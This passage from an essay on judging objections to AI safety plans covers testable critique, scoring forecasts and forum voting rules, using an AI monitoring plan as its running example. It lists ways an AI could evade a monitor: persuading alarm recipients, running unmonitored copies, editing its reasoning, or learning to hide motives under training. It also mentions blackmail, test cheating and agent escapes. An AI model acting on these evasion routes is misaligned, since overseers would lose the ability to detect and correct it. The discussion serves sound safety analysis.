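The critic's remark is a short form of the last premise. Kovarik and colleagues list four ways in which an AI could escape a restriction, and each of them suggests a different objection to the monitoring plan:

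| Way of escaping a restriction | Objection to the monitoring plan |
|---|---|
| Acting through people or organisations | The model persuades whoever receives the alarms to ignore them |
| Using tools or making copies | The model runs a copy of itself where there is no monitor |
| Disrupting the restriction | The model alters its written reasoning before the monitor reads it |
| Doing something that nobody foresaw | Not stated |

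A designer can investigate any of the first three objections. The last may turn out to be the one that matters, but it is a general warning that plans have unknown flaws, and it gives her nothing to repair. An evasive critic switches from one objection to another. When the designer shows that the model can't copy itself, he says it will persuade somebody instead. That may also be a fair objection, but he should first admit that the one about copying has failed.

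Kovarik and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete. Suppose the critic instead raises the familiar worry that penalising the first model for each alarm will teach it to hide its reasons. He has now named the step that would fail, because the plan relies on the model's written reasoning to show why it acts.

### Asking how much

The critic may be right that training pushes in this direction, but the push could be too weak to matter. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) guesses that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force above zero as arbitrarily strong. In her examples, people hear that there is some pressure for AI systems to become agents that pursue goals, and they expect extreme agents almost immediately. They also dismiss a delay if it can't last forever, and a regulation if it would miss some dangerous projects. Grace replies that "things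 in the real world often come down to actual finite quantities". She calls her guess weak and "very possibly an unfair diagnosis", and she didn't count how often people make this mistake.

A reader of Nuño Sempere's essay on high risk estimates quoted her remark as one of their main reasons for hesitating to accept arguments for doom. In the reader's experience, stories about an AI taking over the world rarely dealt with practical obstacles, such as getting into a laboratory good enough to make a new pathogen, or keeping people from cutting off the power. The reader admitted they hadn't read widely and might have missed the answers.

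Grace also gives historical examples of slow progress despite strong incentives. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn this into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. So the objection "they will build it anyway" is incomplete until somebody estimates how soon, and how much a given law or agreement would delay it. The example doesn't show that the incentives to build advanced AI are weak, since companies are pursuing it far harder than anyone pursued penicillin in the 1930s.

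Kovarik and colleagues similarly distinguish two versions of their claim. The version they make is about what happens when an AI pursues its goal to the extreme. A quantitative version would estimate how much optimisation it takes to cause harm and how this depends on the goal. Proving the first version would not show whether next year's models are dangerous.

The size of the effect matters in the monitoring plan too. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of deceptive acts before anyone trains the model against it (these figures are again invented). The critic thinks training will lower this rate, but it could fall to 80% or to 2%. If the model needs ten deceptive acts to do serious damage, and the monitor has an independent chance of catching each, the model would get away with all ten about once in ten million attempts if the catch rate is 80%, and 82% of the time if it is 2%. If a single act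 is enough, the model would succeed 20% of the time even at the higher catch rate, which is bad enough to rule out the plan. The chances may also not be independent, because a model that finds one blind spot can use it ten times, and then ten acts are hardly more difficult to hide than one.

A testable objection states the conditions under which a method would fail and roughly how badly, such as "After a model has been trained against this monitor for a long time, I expect the monitor to miss more than half of what it used to catch." An objection about "a sufficiently intelligent system" is too vague to test if it doesn't specify how intelligent. If the monitor's designer plans to use it only on the next generation of models, the objection could be true of later systems without counting against her plan.

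### Asking what would count against it

The critic could propose that the developers plant the same hidden motive in two copies of a model and train only one against the monitor. If the monitor then detects the motive equally often in both, the critic was wrong about models like these.

If a critic would become more worried when a monitor detects deception in a set of models, he has to become less worried, at least slightly, when it detects none. His current estimate of the probability that the models are deceptive should equal the average of the estimates he would have after each result, weighted by how likely he thinks each result is. If he is at 60% and one of two equally likely results would take him to 70%, the other has to take him to 50%. An evasive critic counts both results in his favour by claiming that when the monitor detects no deception, the models have learned to hide it.

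The experiment must also allow the failure to happen. Kovarik and colleagues illustrate this with a rocket. Alice has pointed it straight at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test Bob's argument, however accurate it is in other ways. Similarly, if the AI never receives feedback from the monitor's alarms, the experiment can't test whether such feedback teaches it to hide its reasons. The designer and the critic should agree on the set-up before they see the result, or whoever loses will be tempted to call it unfair.

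### Asking whether it applies to every plan

An objection that applies equally to every plan doesn't help a grant panel choose between them. It could still matter to a donor deciding whether to fund any of them or to campaign for slower AI development instead. So a critic can keep a general objection, but he should say that it is general. He is being evasive if he declares the rival plans doomed as well without saying what they have in common.

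In the example, the critic can draw a clear boundary. His objection applies to any plan that trains a model on the monitor's verdicts, and not to one in which the alarms only alert people. This suggests a repair, which is to keep the verdicts out of training. (The repair may leak. If the developers retrain the model each time an alarm embarrasses them, and stop when the alarms stop, they are selecting for a quiet monitor again.)

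A critic can make the objection "Optimisation will find a way round it" testable by restating it as "If you train the model on the monitor's verdicts, the monitor will miss more than half of the deception it used to catch." The designer can then check whether the critic is right by comparing a copy of the model trained this way with one that was not.

### The argument about "defeaters"

Gietelink Oldenziel's post against blanket dismissals of mainstream alignment research led to a long argument. A critic of the mainstream asked what someone should do after explaining several "defeaters" to tens or hundreds of newcomers and seeing them still do research that the defeaters would ruin. A defender of mainstream work asked what a defeater was and requested examples.

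The critic supplied some defeaters, which are things that would make various alignment plans fail, and referred to a section of *AGI ruin* for a list. Two examples were that the things researchers study in an AI may change once it reflects on itself, and that interpretability and neuroscience work at the wrong level of abstraction. When the defender wanted a more direct explanation of the second, the critic compared such work to learning about arithmetic by studying the transistors in a calculator. Somebody who describes a mind only in terms of its smallest parts will lose sight of what it thinks and wants.

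This is a fairly good answer to the question of which step fails. Interpretability researchers hope to learn about an AI's goals by examining its components, and the critic said why this might not work. A third participant could then test the idea against another case, the way children resemble their parents, where the question was whether the right level to examine was noses and eyebrows, genes, or the relation between the two. The critic agreed that discovering genes was very important, but thought that people trying to align a mind need to know which fairly small structures in it determine what it does. The third participant still worried that an AI that understood its own low-level workings better than people do could exploit them, but each had given reasons the other could examine.

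The defender asked what theory the critic would offer instead and what practical use it would have. The critic called this a derail. It was reasonable to be curious, but the critic was right that a person can know something won't work without knowing what would.

The argument then moved from the research to the researchers. The defender said that people in these fields understood the problem very well and that many were thinking deeply about it. The critic replied, "I don't believe you." Conversations with many people in alignment, and their choice of research, had made the critic confident that most of them didn't understand the defeaters. Nobody else could check the conversations, and the choice of research is weak evidence, because somebody who understands a defeater and expects to overcome it might choose the same project. But the defender gave even less evidence, naming nobody who understood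 the problem and quoting no explanation of it. The defender also wrote as if the critic wanted to outlaw interpretability, which the critic angrily denied. The defender later apologised for being too combative.

Neither the critic nor the defender asked what would count against either claim. To test the claim about researchers, somebody could ask 20 interpretability researchers to write a page explaining the abstraction problem. The critic would mark these pages, mixed with a few by people the critic thinks do understand it, without seeing the names. If 15 of the 20 researchers passed, the critic would have misjudged the field, and if only two passed, the defender would have. The claim that interpretability researchers are working at the wrong level needs different evidence. It would count against that claim if they could use a model's components to identify a goal the model had never displayed,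 and then correctly predict how it would behave in a new situation.

Toward the end, another member proposed a milder definition of a defeater, as a problem that must be solved before anyone can align sufficiently powerful systems. Under this definition, research that ignores a defeater may still be useful, perhaps by preventing an earlier and smaller disaster. If the two had agreed on this at the start, they probably wouldn't have argued about banning anything, though they would still have needed to settle what counts as "sufficiently powerful".

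### Whether arguments for doom are unfalsifiable

Some people think the most famous bleak arguments would fail the fourth question no matter how patiently someone asked it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company that aims to automate human work, so they would lose a lot if governments stopped the development of more powerful AI, as the book recommends. They don't hide this conflict of interest, and they open by acknowledging that their critics think their work will destroy the world. The conflict is a good reason to check whether they describe the book fairly, but it doesn't show that the charge is wrong.

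Barnett and colleagues want the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's book to make testable predictions about systems that come before superintelligence, and they think it makes none. They don't ask for proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists, which they say would be unreasonable. Their main example is friendly chatbots. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a chatbot's friendliness weak evidence about its goals, because its makers trained it to talk that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody would believe it without specific evidence. They conclude that the book's method is closer to theology than to science.

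The cookie example shows that a hidden motive isn't likely just because it is possible. But people know from long experience that very few coworkers are poisoners, and they have no such experience of superhuman AI. If a safe chatbot and a dangerous one are about equally likely to talk in a friendly way, friendly talk hardly changes either side's estimate of the danger, and the argument returns to how likely each side thought the danger was beforehand.

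The essay also conflicts with its own title, which calls the book's theory unfalsifiable. Barnett and colleagues think the theory would most naturally predict that people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and they point out that this rarely or never happens. If the theory does predict this, it has been tested and is false. They also argue that the book's examples of AI misbehaviour, such as blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and Grok's antisemitism, are human vices, which suggests that AI systems have human drives rather than alien ones. But people have committed nearly every vice, so it is hard to say what behaviour the theory of human drives would rule out.

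In *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a reply on LessWrong, S.K. offers one candidate, the spiral-obsessed persona that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed. S.K. also restates the book's argument chapter by chapter in a few paragraphs, which suggests that its premises are easier to find than Mechanize's essay claims. S.K.'s most important point is that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model with hostile goals would gain nothing by trying.

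The strongest reply to the charge is that two theories, that AI will kill everyone and that it won't, may predict the same observations until an AI is powerful enough to succeed. Another LessWrong member made this point to Barnett when he raised an earlier version of the charge. If so, nobody can test the theories against each other in time, which is unfortunate for everyone but doesn't make either theory less likely. Anyone who rejects the forecast of doom as untestable would also have to reject the reassuring one.

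Kovarik and colleagues give another reason to expect this. Nobody should test the extinction claim directly unless they are already confident it is false. A theoretical model would have to let the AI take apart almost anything in its world and escape its restrictions in at least one of the four ways. Each of these abilities makes the model more complicated, yet it must stay simple enough for experts to work out the AI's best strategy. They conclude that the danger might be "invisible to current scientific methods", whether or not it is real.

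If this reply is right and nothing anyone has seen so far distinguishes the two theories, then observations of AI can't justify great confidence in doom, and that confidence has to rest entirely on the theoretical argument. Pessimists who have grown more confident because of evidence must also have seen something that could have made them less confident. One participant in the discussion with Barnett said they had become gloomier partly because people kept giving bad reasons for hope, and predicted that the field would continue to lack a clear theory of alignment. This prediction is more about researchers than about AI, but it could turn out to be wrong.

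When asked for predictions, Yudkowsky has said that endpoints are easier to predict than the path to them. His supporters mention chess, where a person who can't guess a strong program's moves can be sure it will win. Barnett objected that this comparison assumes two sides, a contest only one can win, and an AI that wants to win it. Another commenter offered a better comparison. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth may not know its colour, but can say where telescopes should see it on the way. A listener should likewise ask pessimists only for predictions that their theory implies and that optimists would dispute.

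Some bleak arguments pass this test, including the one in *AGI ruin* about training against a detector. S.K. thinks that to reject the book's argument, a reader would have to show that extremely powerful AI is impossible, that tests on weaker systems are enough to align it, or that alignment carries over easily from weaker systems to stronger ones. Researchers can partly test the last claim by checking how well fixes made in one generation of models survive in the next. The result would provide some evidence about superintelligence, though weak.

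Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through many intermediate stages, in which people can notice problems and correct them, as they have with cars and planes. They should also say what would make them doubt this, such as a dangerous fault that returned in every new generation despite repeated repairs. The attack on Hugging Face, eight months after their essay, shows why it is better to say so early. Pessimists and optimists can both claim the attack as support, but it is weak evidence for either side unless that side said beforehand what it expected.

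### When an honest critic cannot explain

Some critics who try to answer all five questions will fail at the second, but they may still have noticed something real. The group can record the worry, limit how much it counts in the decision, and set a date to return to it.

The record should contain the critic's own words, the version of the plan they objected to, and anything that would make them less worried. A colleague can find out what would make them less worried by asking them to imagine changes to the plan. For example, would they still worry if a person also read some of the reasoning, or if the model never received feedback from the monitor? If one change removes most of the worry, the objection is probably about the step that was changed. If no change makes a difference, the critic may be worried about AI in general rather than this plan.

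The group should set a limit in advance on how much weight the worry can get. With a maximum likelihood ratio of 1.5, for example, the worry could raise a 60% chance of failure to 69% at most. The group might raise the limit for a critic with a good record on similar plans, but it shouldn't count the worry again each time the critic repeats it. A modest change in the odds can still justify a precaution with little downside, such as postponing an irreversible step.

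The date should come before any such step. By then the critic has had a fair chance to look, so if they still haven't named anything, that is mild evidence in the plan's favour, as in the last row of the first table. The group can allow an extension if the critic gives a reason, such as an experiment that finishes next week. Otherwise the group stops counting the worry against the plan but keeps it on record, because somebody else may later be able to explain it.

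An entry for the monitoring plan might read: "3 March: The critic thinks the monitor will miss something in how the model describes its own doubts, but hasn't named a step yet. The critic would be less worried if a person read one transcript in fifty. We will discuss this again on 31 March or before anyone trains on the monitor's verdicts, whichever comes first."

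## How to keep score of warnings and reassurances

A group that records people's worries about its plans will eventually want to know whose worries came true. Memory is a poor guide, because people notice disasters far more readily than their absence. In *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, lc describes this effect in computer security, where nobody notices when a large company doesn't suffer a ransomware attack. Someone who correctly dismisses a type of attack seems to be stating the obvious, and if someone wrongly calls it important, everybody forgets within three years. The easiest way to earn a reputation for foresight is therefore to list everything that could go wrong and collect "oracle points" when some of it does.

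lc is summarising an argument that the blogger Scott Alexander makes in *From Nostradamus To Fukuyama*. Nostradamus, a sixteenth-century French physician, wrote 942 obscure prophecies without dates, so his admirers can find one to fit almost any event. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in 1992 that liberal democracy was the last form of government anyone would need. Alexander gives this theory a C-minus, since nobody has found a compelling alternative but China has stayed autocratic and grown rich. Yet after every crisis, from the attacks of September 2001 to Russia's war in Ukraine, commentators have announced that Fukuyama was wrong, and nobody writes a headline about him in a quiet year.

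Alexander expected the same thing to happen to Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about AI progress. If Marcus doubts 50 predictions of enormous advances over ten years and one comes true, he will have been right 49 times, but people will quote him on the one he missed. Alexander himself expected many such advances, so he wasn't defending an ally.

Neither writer measured any of this, and Alexander had a grievance, because readers had mocked him for years over a reassuring forecast about Donald Trump. The effect mostly protects vague warnings, because critics can easily find and quote a gloomy forecast with a date on it, such as the one about nanotechnology in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. Sometimes a critic looks like an alarmist only because a designer repaired the flaw the critic pointed out, which prevented the disaster.

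### Counting hits and scoring probabilities

To correct for selective memory, a group can ask people for probabilities and score all of them, including the ones about things that never happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

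Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a critic lists 40 ways in which AI projects will fail over the next three years, and 8 of them occur (all figures here are invented). Someone who counts only hits will credit the critic with eight successes. The Brier score also counts the misses. It averages the squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the failure occurs, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If the critic gave each failure an 80% chance, the score is (8 × 0.04 + 32 × 0.64) / 40 = 0.52, much worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. If the critic gave each failure a 20% chance, the same list scores 0.16.

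| What the forecaster said about the 40 failures | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 80% for each | 0.52 |
| 50% for each | 0.25 |
| 0% for each | 0.20 |
| 20% for each | 0.16 |
| 60% for ten of them, of which six occurred, and 5% for the other thirty, of which two occurred | 0.11 |

The forecaster who said nothing would go wrong scores much better than the one who said 80%, though people relying on memory would rank them the other way round. The last forecaster does best, and is the only one in the table who helps anyone decide which failures to prepare for. Saying 20% about everything is honest and well calibrated, but it doesn't help a project manager decide where to look.

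The Brier score barely penalizes the terrible mistake of calling a rare catastrophe impossible. If one project in 100 ends in disaster, a forecaster who gives every project a 1% chance of disaster scores 0.0099, and one who says disaster is impossible scores 0.01. A logarithmic score is stricter. It measures, in bits, how surprised a forecaster should be by the outcome, and each halving of the stated probability adds one bit. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 50% chance scores one bit, one who gave it 25% scores two, and one who called it impossible scores an infinite number.

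### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Christiano recorded their forecasts a few months later in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano eventually treated as exactly 16%.

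AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Math Olympiad in July 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Readers of Christiano's post at first disagreed about whether the announced result met the bet's terms. But a participant in the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had said beforehand that they would concede or claim victory if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July had answered enough of that year's questions fully correctly. A commenter later reported that the market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming".

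The likelihood ratio is 0.16 divided by 0.08, or 2 in Yudkowsky's favour, which Christiano called one bit of credit. If no AI had won, the ratio would have been 0.92 divided by 0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, which is an eighth of a bit. Christiano at first suggested that someone who had trusted both men equally should now give the winner twice as much weight. A commenter thought 1.05 times was closer to right, and Christiano agreed that his figure was unreasonable as a recommendation. Both men had spent only a few hours thinking about the question, and people already had plenty of other evidence about them.

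Yudkowsky won because the gold medal surprised him less than it surprised Christiano. Going by his recorded figure, he still thought it would probably not happen, though he could easily be remembered as having predicted it. Others also thought it more likely than Christiano did. One reader of the post gave 30%, and another believed that most people working in deep learning would go above 16%.

Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his mind. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, which doubles the odds, and his probability of a sudden takeoff would rise from 30% to 50%. Michael Vassar, a party to a separate wager described in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, asked the other bettor how anyone turns winning such a bet into people actually updating. Publishing the size of the update in advance partly answers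 his question, because other people will notice if the loser ignores it.

All these updates concern how fast AI becomes capable. Christiano thought the bet mostly tested one intuition about a field he had never worked in, and that it was weak evidence even about whether AI progress is generally smooth. It is weaker evidence about whether an alignment plan will fail. An AI was about as likely to win gold by 2025 whether or not the seminar's monitoring plan would work, so the likelihood ratio for that plan is close to one. Faster progress does count against a plan that needs twenty years of research, because there may not be that much time.

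### Scoring the optimists

A forecast that AI won't manage something for a long time is a reassurance, at least to anyone who worries about having too little time. The Olympiad result was a bad failure for some of these. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 169 people to forecast various threats to humanity and developments related to them. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions. The typical superforecaster expected AI to win gold in 2035. Set beside the two men's forecasts, which used slightly different terms, the groups' probabilities look like this:

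| Forecaster | Chance given to gold by 2025 | Brier score | Surprise, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 2.6 |
| Experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 | 3.5 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 3.6 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 5.4 |

Every score in the table is poor, and the people who sounded most reassuring did worst. The same was true of forecasts for three standard tests of language models. Across those tests and the Olympiad, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

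Judging the superforecasters by these four questions alone would repeat the mistake people make about Fukuyama. Over the 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both were too hopeful about green technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change, even though that rule would have missed the progress in AI completely. The rule earned a respectable score partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't occur.

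### Yudkowsky and Hanson, fifteen years later

People seldom attach probabilities to what they say in an argument, so somebody who wants to score old statements has to interpret them first. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) is a careful attempt. "FOOM" is Yudkowsky's word for the explosion of intelligence in his 2008 debate with Hanson, which fills some 700 pages with its later additions. The comparison sticks to this one collection, which limits cherry-picking, and asks of each prediction which man's followers the next fifteen years would have surprised more. It treats five predictions as fairly clear:

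| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yes | Probably not | Yudkowsky, slightly, since both were very unsure |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs become standard | Hanson |
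| Will an improvement to one AI carry over to others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| Does progress depend more on clever algorithms than on computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |

On the last question, Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996. The computing power used in machine learning then doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, and the results nearly always depended on those increases. Overall, Hanson probably did a little better, though a reader who weighted the questions differently could call it a draw or a clear win for Hanson.

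Readers disputed even the clear cases. Two would have given the third question to Yudkowsky, because companies mostly train each new system from scratch and reuse little of the old one. Others cited research in which people combined networks by averaging their weights, but conceded that this usually works only if the networks started with the same weights. Another reader thought that sending modern papers back to 2008 would have sped up AI more than sending modern chips, which would favour Yudkowsky on the fifth question.

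The arguments got worse where the original statements were vague. Yudkowsky has said he argued in the debate that people design cars without having a special brain region for it, and that GPT-3, a simple system with many abilities, supported him even more strongly than he expected. The comparison's author searched the text for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and found related claims but not that one. One related claim was that a few deep insights separate existing AI from the human level. Yudkowsky looks right if that meant successful systems would have simple designs, but Hanson looks right if it meant progress would come from a few flashes of insight instead of hundreds of small refinements. Similarly, one reader thought Hanson's view implied that today's methods couldn't work at all, since Hanson expected each skill to need its own engineering.

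A later reviewer distinguished forecasters from astrologers, whose skill is writing things that people will later read as correct predictions. The reviewer thought that if people still argue about whether a prediction came true long after its date has passed, it may have been astrology. This seems a little harsh on two men who were trying to work out a new subject rather than build a record. But it supports the comparison's advice to ignore anyone who claims a great track record without pointing to specific predictions.

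### Why near-term questions settle so little

If two camps disagree about a catastrophe, they could look for a nearer event they also disagree about and wait to see whether it happens. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried this in April and May 2023, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. Most of the worried group were suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, or by other effective altruists. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

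The participants worked on this for eight weeks. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant put in 31. Every two weeks, each person had a call with someone from the other camp. They summarised each other's views and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising ones.

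The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median worried participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered theirs said it was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

Rosenberg and colleagues judged each near-term question by how much its answer would narrow the gap between opponents on average, given how likely each answer was. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%. In their illustration of a fairly informative question,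 a sceptic starts at 1%. Bad news, which she thinks 20% likely, raises her estimate only to 3.4%, and good news lowers it to 0.4%.

Popular topics such as AI's near-term effect on the economy, and many measures of what AI can do, did little to separate the camps. This suggests the Olympiad result wouldn't have changed their views much either. The worried participants cared most about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. For each camp, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Giving weight to such changes could be sensible, since those peers have probably learned something, but it is also how an information cascade begins.

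The 5% figure comes from 22 people's guesses about how they would react to news they hadn't yet received, and such guesses may be poor. It also covers only questions that somebody thought of in two months. The camps agreed on a good deal. Both gave about a 90% chance to AI outperforming people at nearly all intellectual work by 2100. One camp put the chance of some severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the other put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement was about speed. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

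### When nobody is left to keep score

If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to calculate its Brier score. As lc remarks about someone who wrote a long list of dangers, many of their predictions will only come true if everyone is dead. The asymmetry in memory is therefore reversed for extinction, because people who warn of it can never get credit for being right, while those who offer reassurance look a little better every year.

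Survival should count for less against a warning than it seems to. Suppose a listener equally trusts two forecasters, a sceptic who gives catastrophe by 2100 a 0.12% chance and another who gives it 20%. If 2100 arrives safely, the likelihood ratio is 0.9988 divided by 0.80, or about 1.25, and the listener's confidence in the sceptic rises from 50% to only 56%. Survival would be far stronger evidence against a forecaster who had said 99%, with a ratio of about 100. This evidence comes only after people have had to decide what to do about AI.

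Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into this when they looked for more bets. Christiano thought it more likely than Yudkowsky did that the world economy would double over some four-year period before the world ended. Christiano was happy to bet on it, but saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end, and then the winnings would be useless to Yudkowsky. They also looked for an event that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and Christiano didn't, but found no clean example that they could settle in time.

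Even what counts as doom is unclear. The comparison of Yudkowsky and Hanson at first listed their estimates of the chance of doom as above 99% and below 1%, respectively. Readers objected that Hanson might be content with a future in which AI replaces humanity, which Yudkowsky would call doom. One reader recalled Hanson putting the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at about 30%.

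Nobody can score forecasts of long-term risk, and forecasters' records on short-term questions don't yet show whose to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried about AI than the least accurate. More questions resolve in 2030 and could change this result.

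### What a group can write down

A seminar or grant panel can still keep a useful record if its questions are about plans. Each question needs a probability, a date, a test that both sides accept and a person to apply the test. The critic and the designer should answer the same question, so that neither gets credit for a prediction the other never disputed.

For example, the critic of the monitoring plan says that once developers train a model on the monitor's verdicts, there is a 70% chance that the monitor will miss more than half of the deception it used to catch. The designer says 15% (both figures are invented). If the monitor does miss that much, the likelihood ratio is 4.7 in the critic's favour, and if it doesn't, the ratio is 2.8 in the designer's. This bet tests a step that the plan depends on, which the Olympiad bet did not. The group should also record the median of everyone's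 forecasts, because the medians in the tournament were much more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts.

If the designer takes the critic's advice and keeps the verdicts out of training, the forecast's condition is never met. The group should then cancel the forecast instead of counting it as a false alarm, and record separately that the warning led to a repair. The critic may still have been wrong, since nobody ran the experiment.

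Reassurances need their own entries because hardly anyone thinks of them as predictions. "The test environment is isolated" is a prediction that no agent will escape. Before another test like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face, each engineer could write down the chance that an agent will escape. Someone could then record the result of every run, including those in which nothing happens.

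## How voting and moderation rules change what critics gain

People rarely attach a probability and a date to an objection. The score they see on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum is karma, the total of the votes on someone's posts and comments. Readers usually vote long before anyone can know whether an objection was right, so karma measures how well people received it.

### How votes become status

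Karma brings attention and influence. High-scoring comments tend to appear near the top of a discussion, and LessWrong's front page shows popular comments to people who haven't opened the discussion. Members with more karma also have stronger votes. According to LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, an ordinary vote is worth one point for a newcomer and two for someone with 1,000 karma. A strong vote, which takes a longer click, starts at one point and rises to 10 at 25,000 karma and 16 at 500,000.

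Suppose three members with 25,000 karma each strongly upvote a bleak one-line comment, and 20 newcomers each give it an ordinary downvote. The upvotes add 30 points and the downvotes subtract 20, so the comment ends up at +10 even though 20 of the 23 voters downvoted it.

In a discussion of LessWrong's voting rules, one user recalls that giving members with more karma stronger votes was partly meant to stop waves of new users from swamping the site's culture. *Revisiting the Karma System*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the members with the most karma are the most active and probably already the most committed to the movement. Weighted votes make the score more informative if established members are better judges of objections, but if those members share a mistake, the weighting protects it, because newcomers who agree with them gain karma and then stronger votes. Finding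 out which is happening would require comparing weighted and unweighted scores with what later turned out to be true, and nobody seems to have done that.

### One vote with several meanings

Readers may upvote a senior researcher's gloomy comment because they find it well argued, agree with it, respect the author, or are glad somebody said it. The comment's score combines all of these votes.

LessWrong has tried to separate approval of a comment from agreement with it. In *Open Thread Jan 2022 Vote Experiment* (2022), readers could score each comment on several qualities, including truth and clarity. One user came close to hating this, saying it slowed down voting and reading and added little. Later that year the site settled on two votes for comments, one for overall approval, which counts towards karma, and one for agreement, which doesn't. Supporters hoped this would reward thoughtful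 arguments for positions that most readers reject.

A comment with 30 karma and an agreement score of −12 has probably impressed people without convincing them. Under the old single-vote system, some people who disagreed would have voted it down, and its author would have learned to say something more popular next time. But if both scores are 30, the author's reputation may have raised both, since voters can see who wrote the comment. The agreement vote applied only to comments, so a bleak post still got a single score.

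Some users disliked the new vote. One couldn't tell what readers meant by giving their comment +8 for approval and −9 for agreement. Another, in the *EA Forum feature suggestion thread*, tended to read a negative score as a consensus against the comment when only two people had disagreed. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, made this clearer by showing how many people voted each way. In its example, ten people agreed and one disagreed, but their weighted total was 19. The Effective Altruism Forum had also adopted the new vote and later combined it with reaction icons on comments, as its *Forum feature update* explains.

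One member had a different complaint, fearing that people who can click "disagree" will feel satisfied and not bother to write down why. This complaint matters more for vague objections. If the member is right, a cryptic remark about a plan may collect disagreement votes without anyone asking which step fails.

Most of the evidence about the second vote is first impressions like these. One early user expected the two scores to usually move together and offered to bet on it. Forums display both totals, so the prediction would be easy to check, but no one seems to have published a count. No one seems to have tested whether unpopular objections did better after the change, either.

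### The case against critics who only ask questions

A critic can also gain standing by asking an author one demanding question after another. Duncan Sabien, who wrote many popular posts on LessWrong, argues against this in *Killing Socrates* (2023). He thinks a community must give more credit to people who build things than to people who only criticise, or it will run out of builders. In his account, Socrates asked others to define their terms, cheerfully agreed that he was a fool when they said the meaning was obvious, and never made a claim that anyone could attack. Sabien calls this "siphoning status without making a corresponding contribution".

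Sabien wants a community to have one or two such critics, because without them nobody will point out obvious flaws. The harm starts when admirers copy them. Writers then face more questions than they care to answer, and the most sensitive of them leave. This leaves critics as a larger share of the community, so writing becomes even less rewarding and more writers leave.

Sabien's evidence is mostly what writers have said. Vaniver, whose comment inspired Sabien's essay, had asked authors what would make them write more for LessWrong, and they said that harsh comments were a major drawback. The commenter they complained about most did not write posts. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum for over seven years, who reposted the essay there anonymously, had more or less stopped posting on both sites for exactly Sabien's reasons. So some writers do leave, but nobody has counted them or the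 readers who would leave a forum where weak posts went unchallenged.

### The ban of August 2025

In August 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, banned Said Achmiz for three years. Achmiz had commented there since 2010 and had built GreaterWrong and another site that hosts the community's founding essays.

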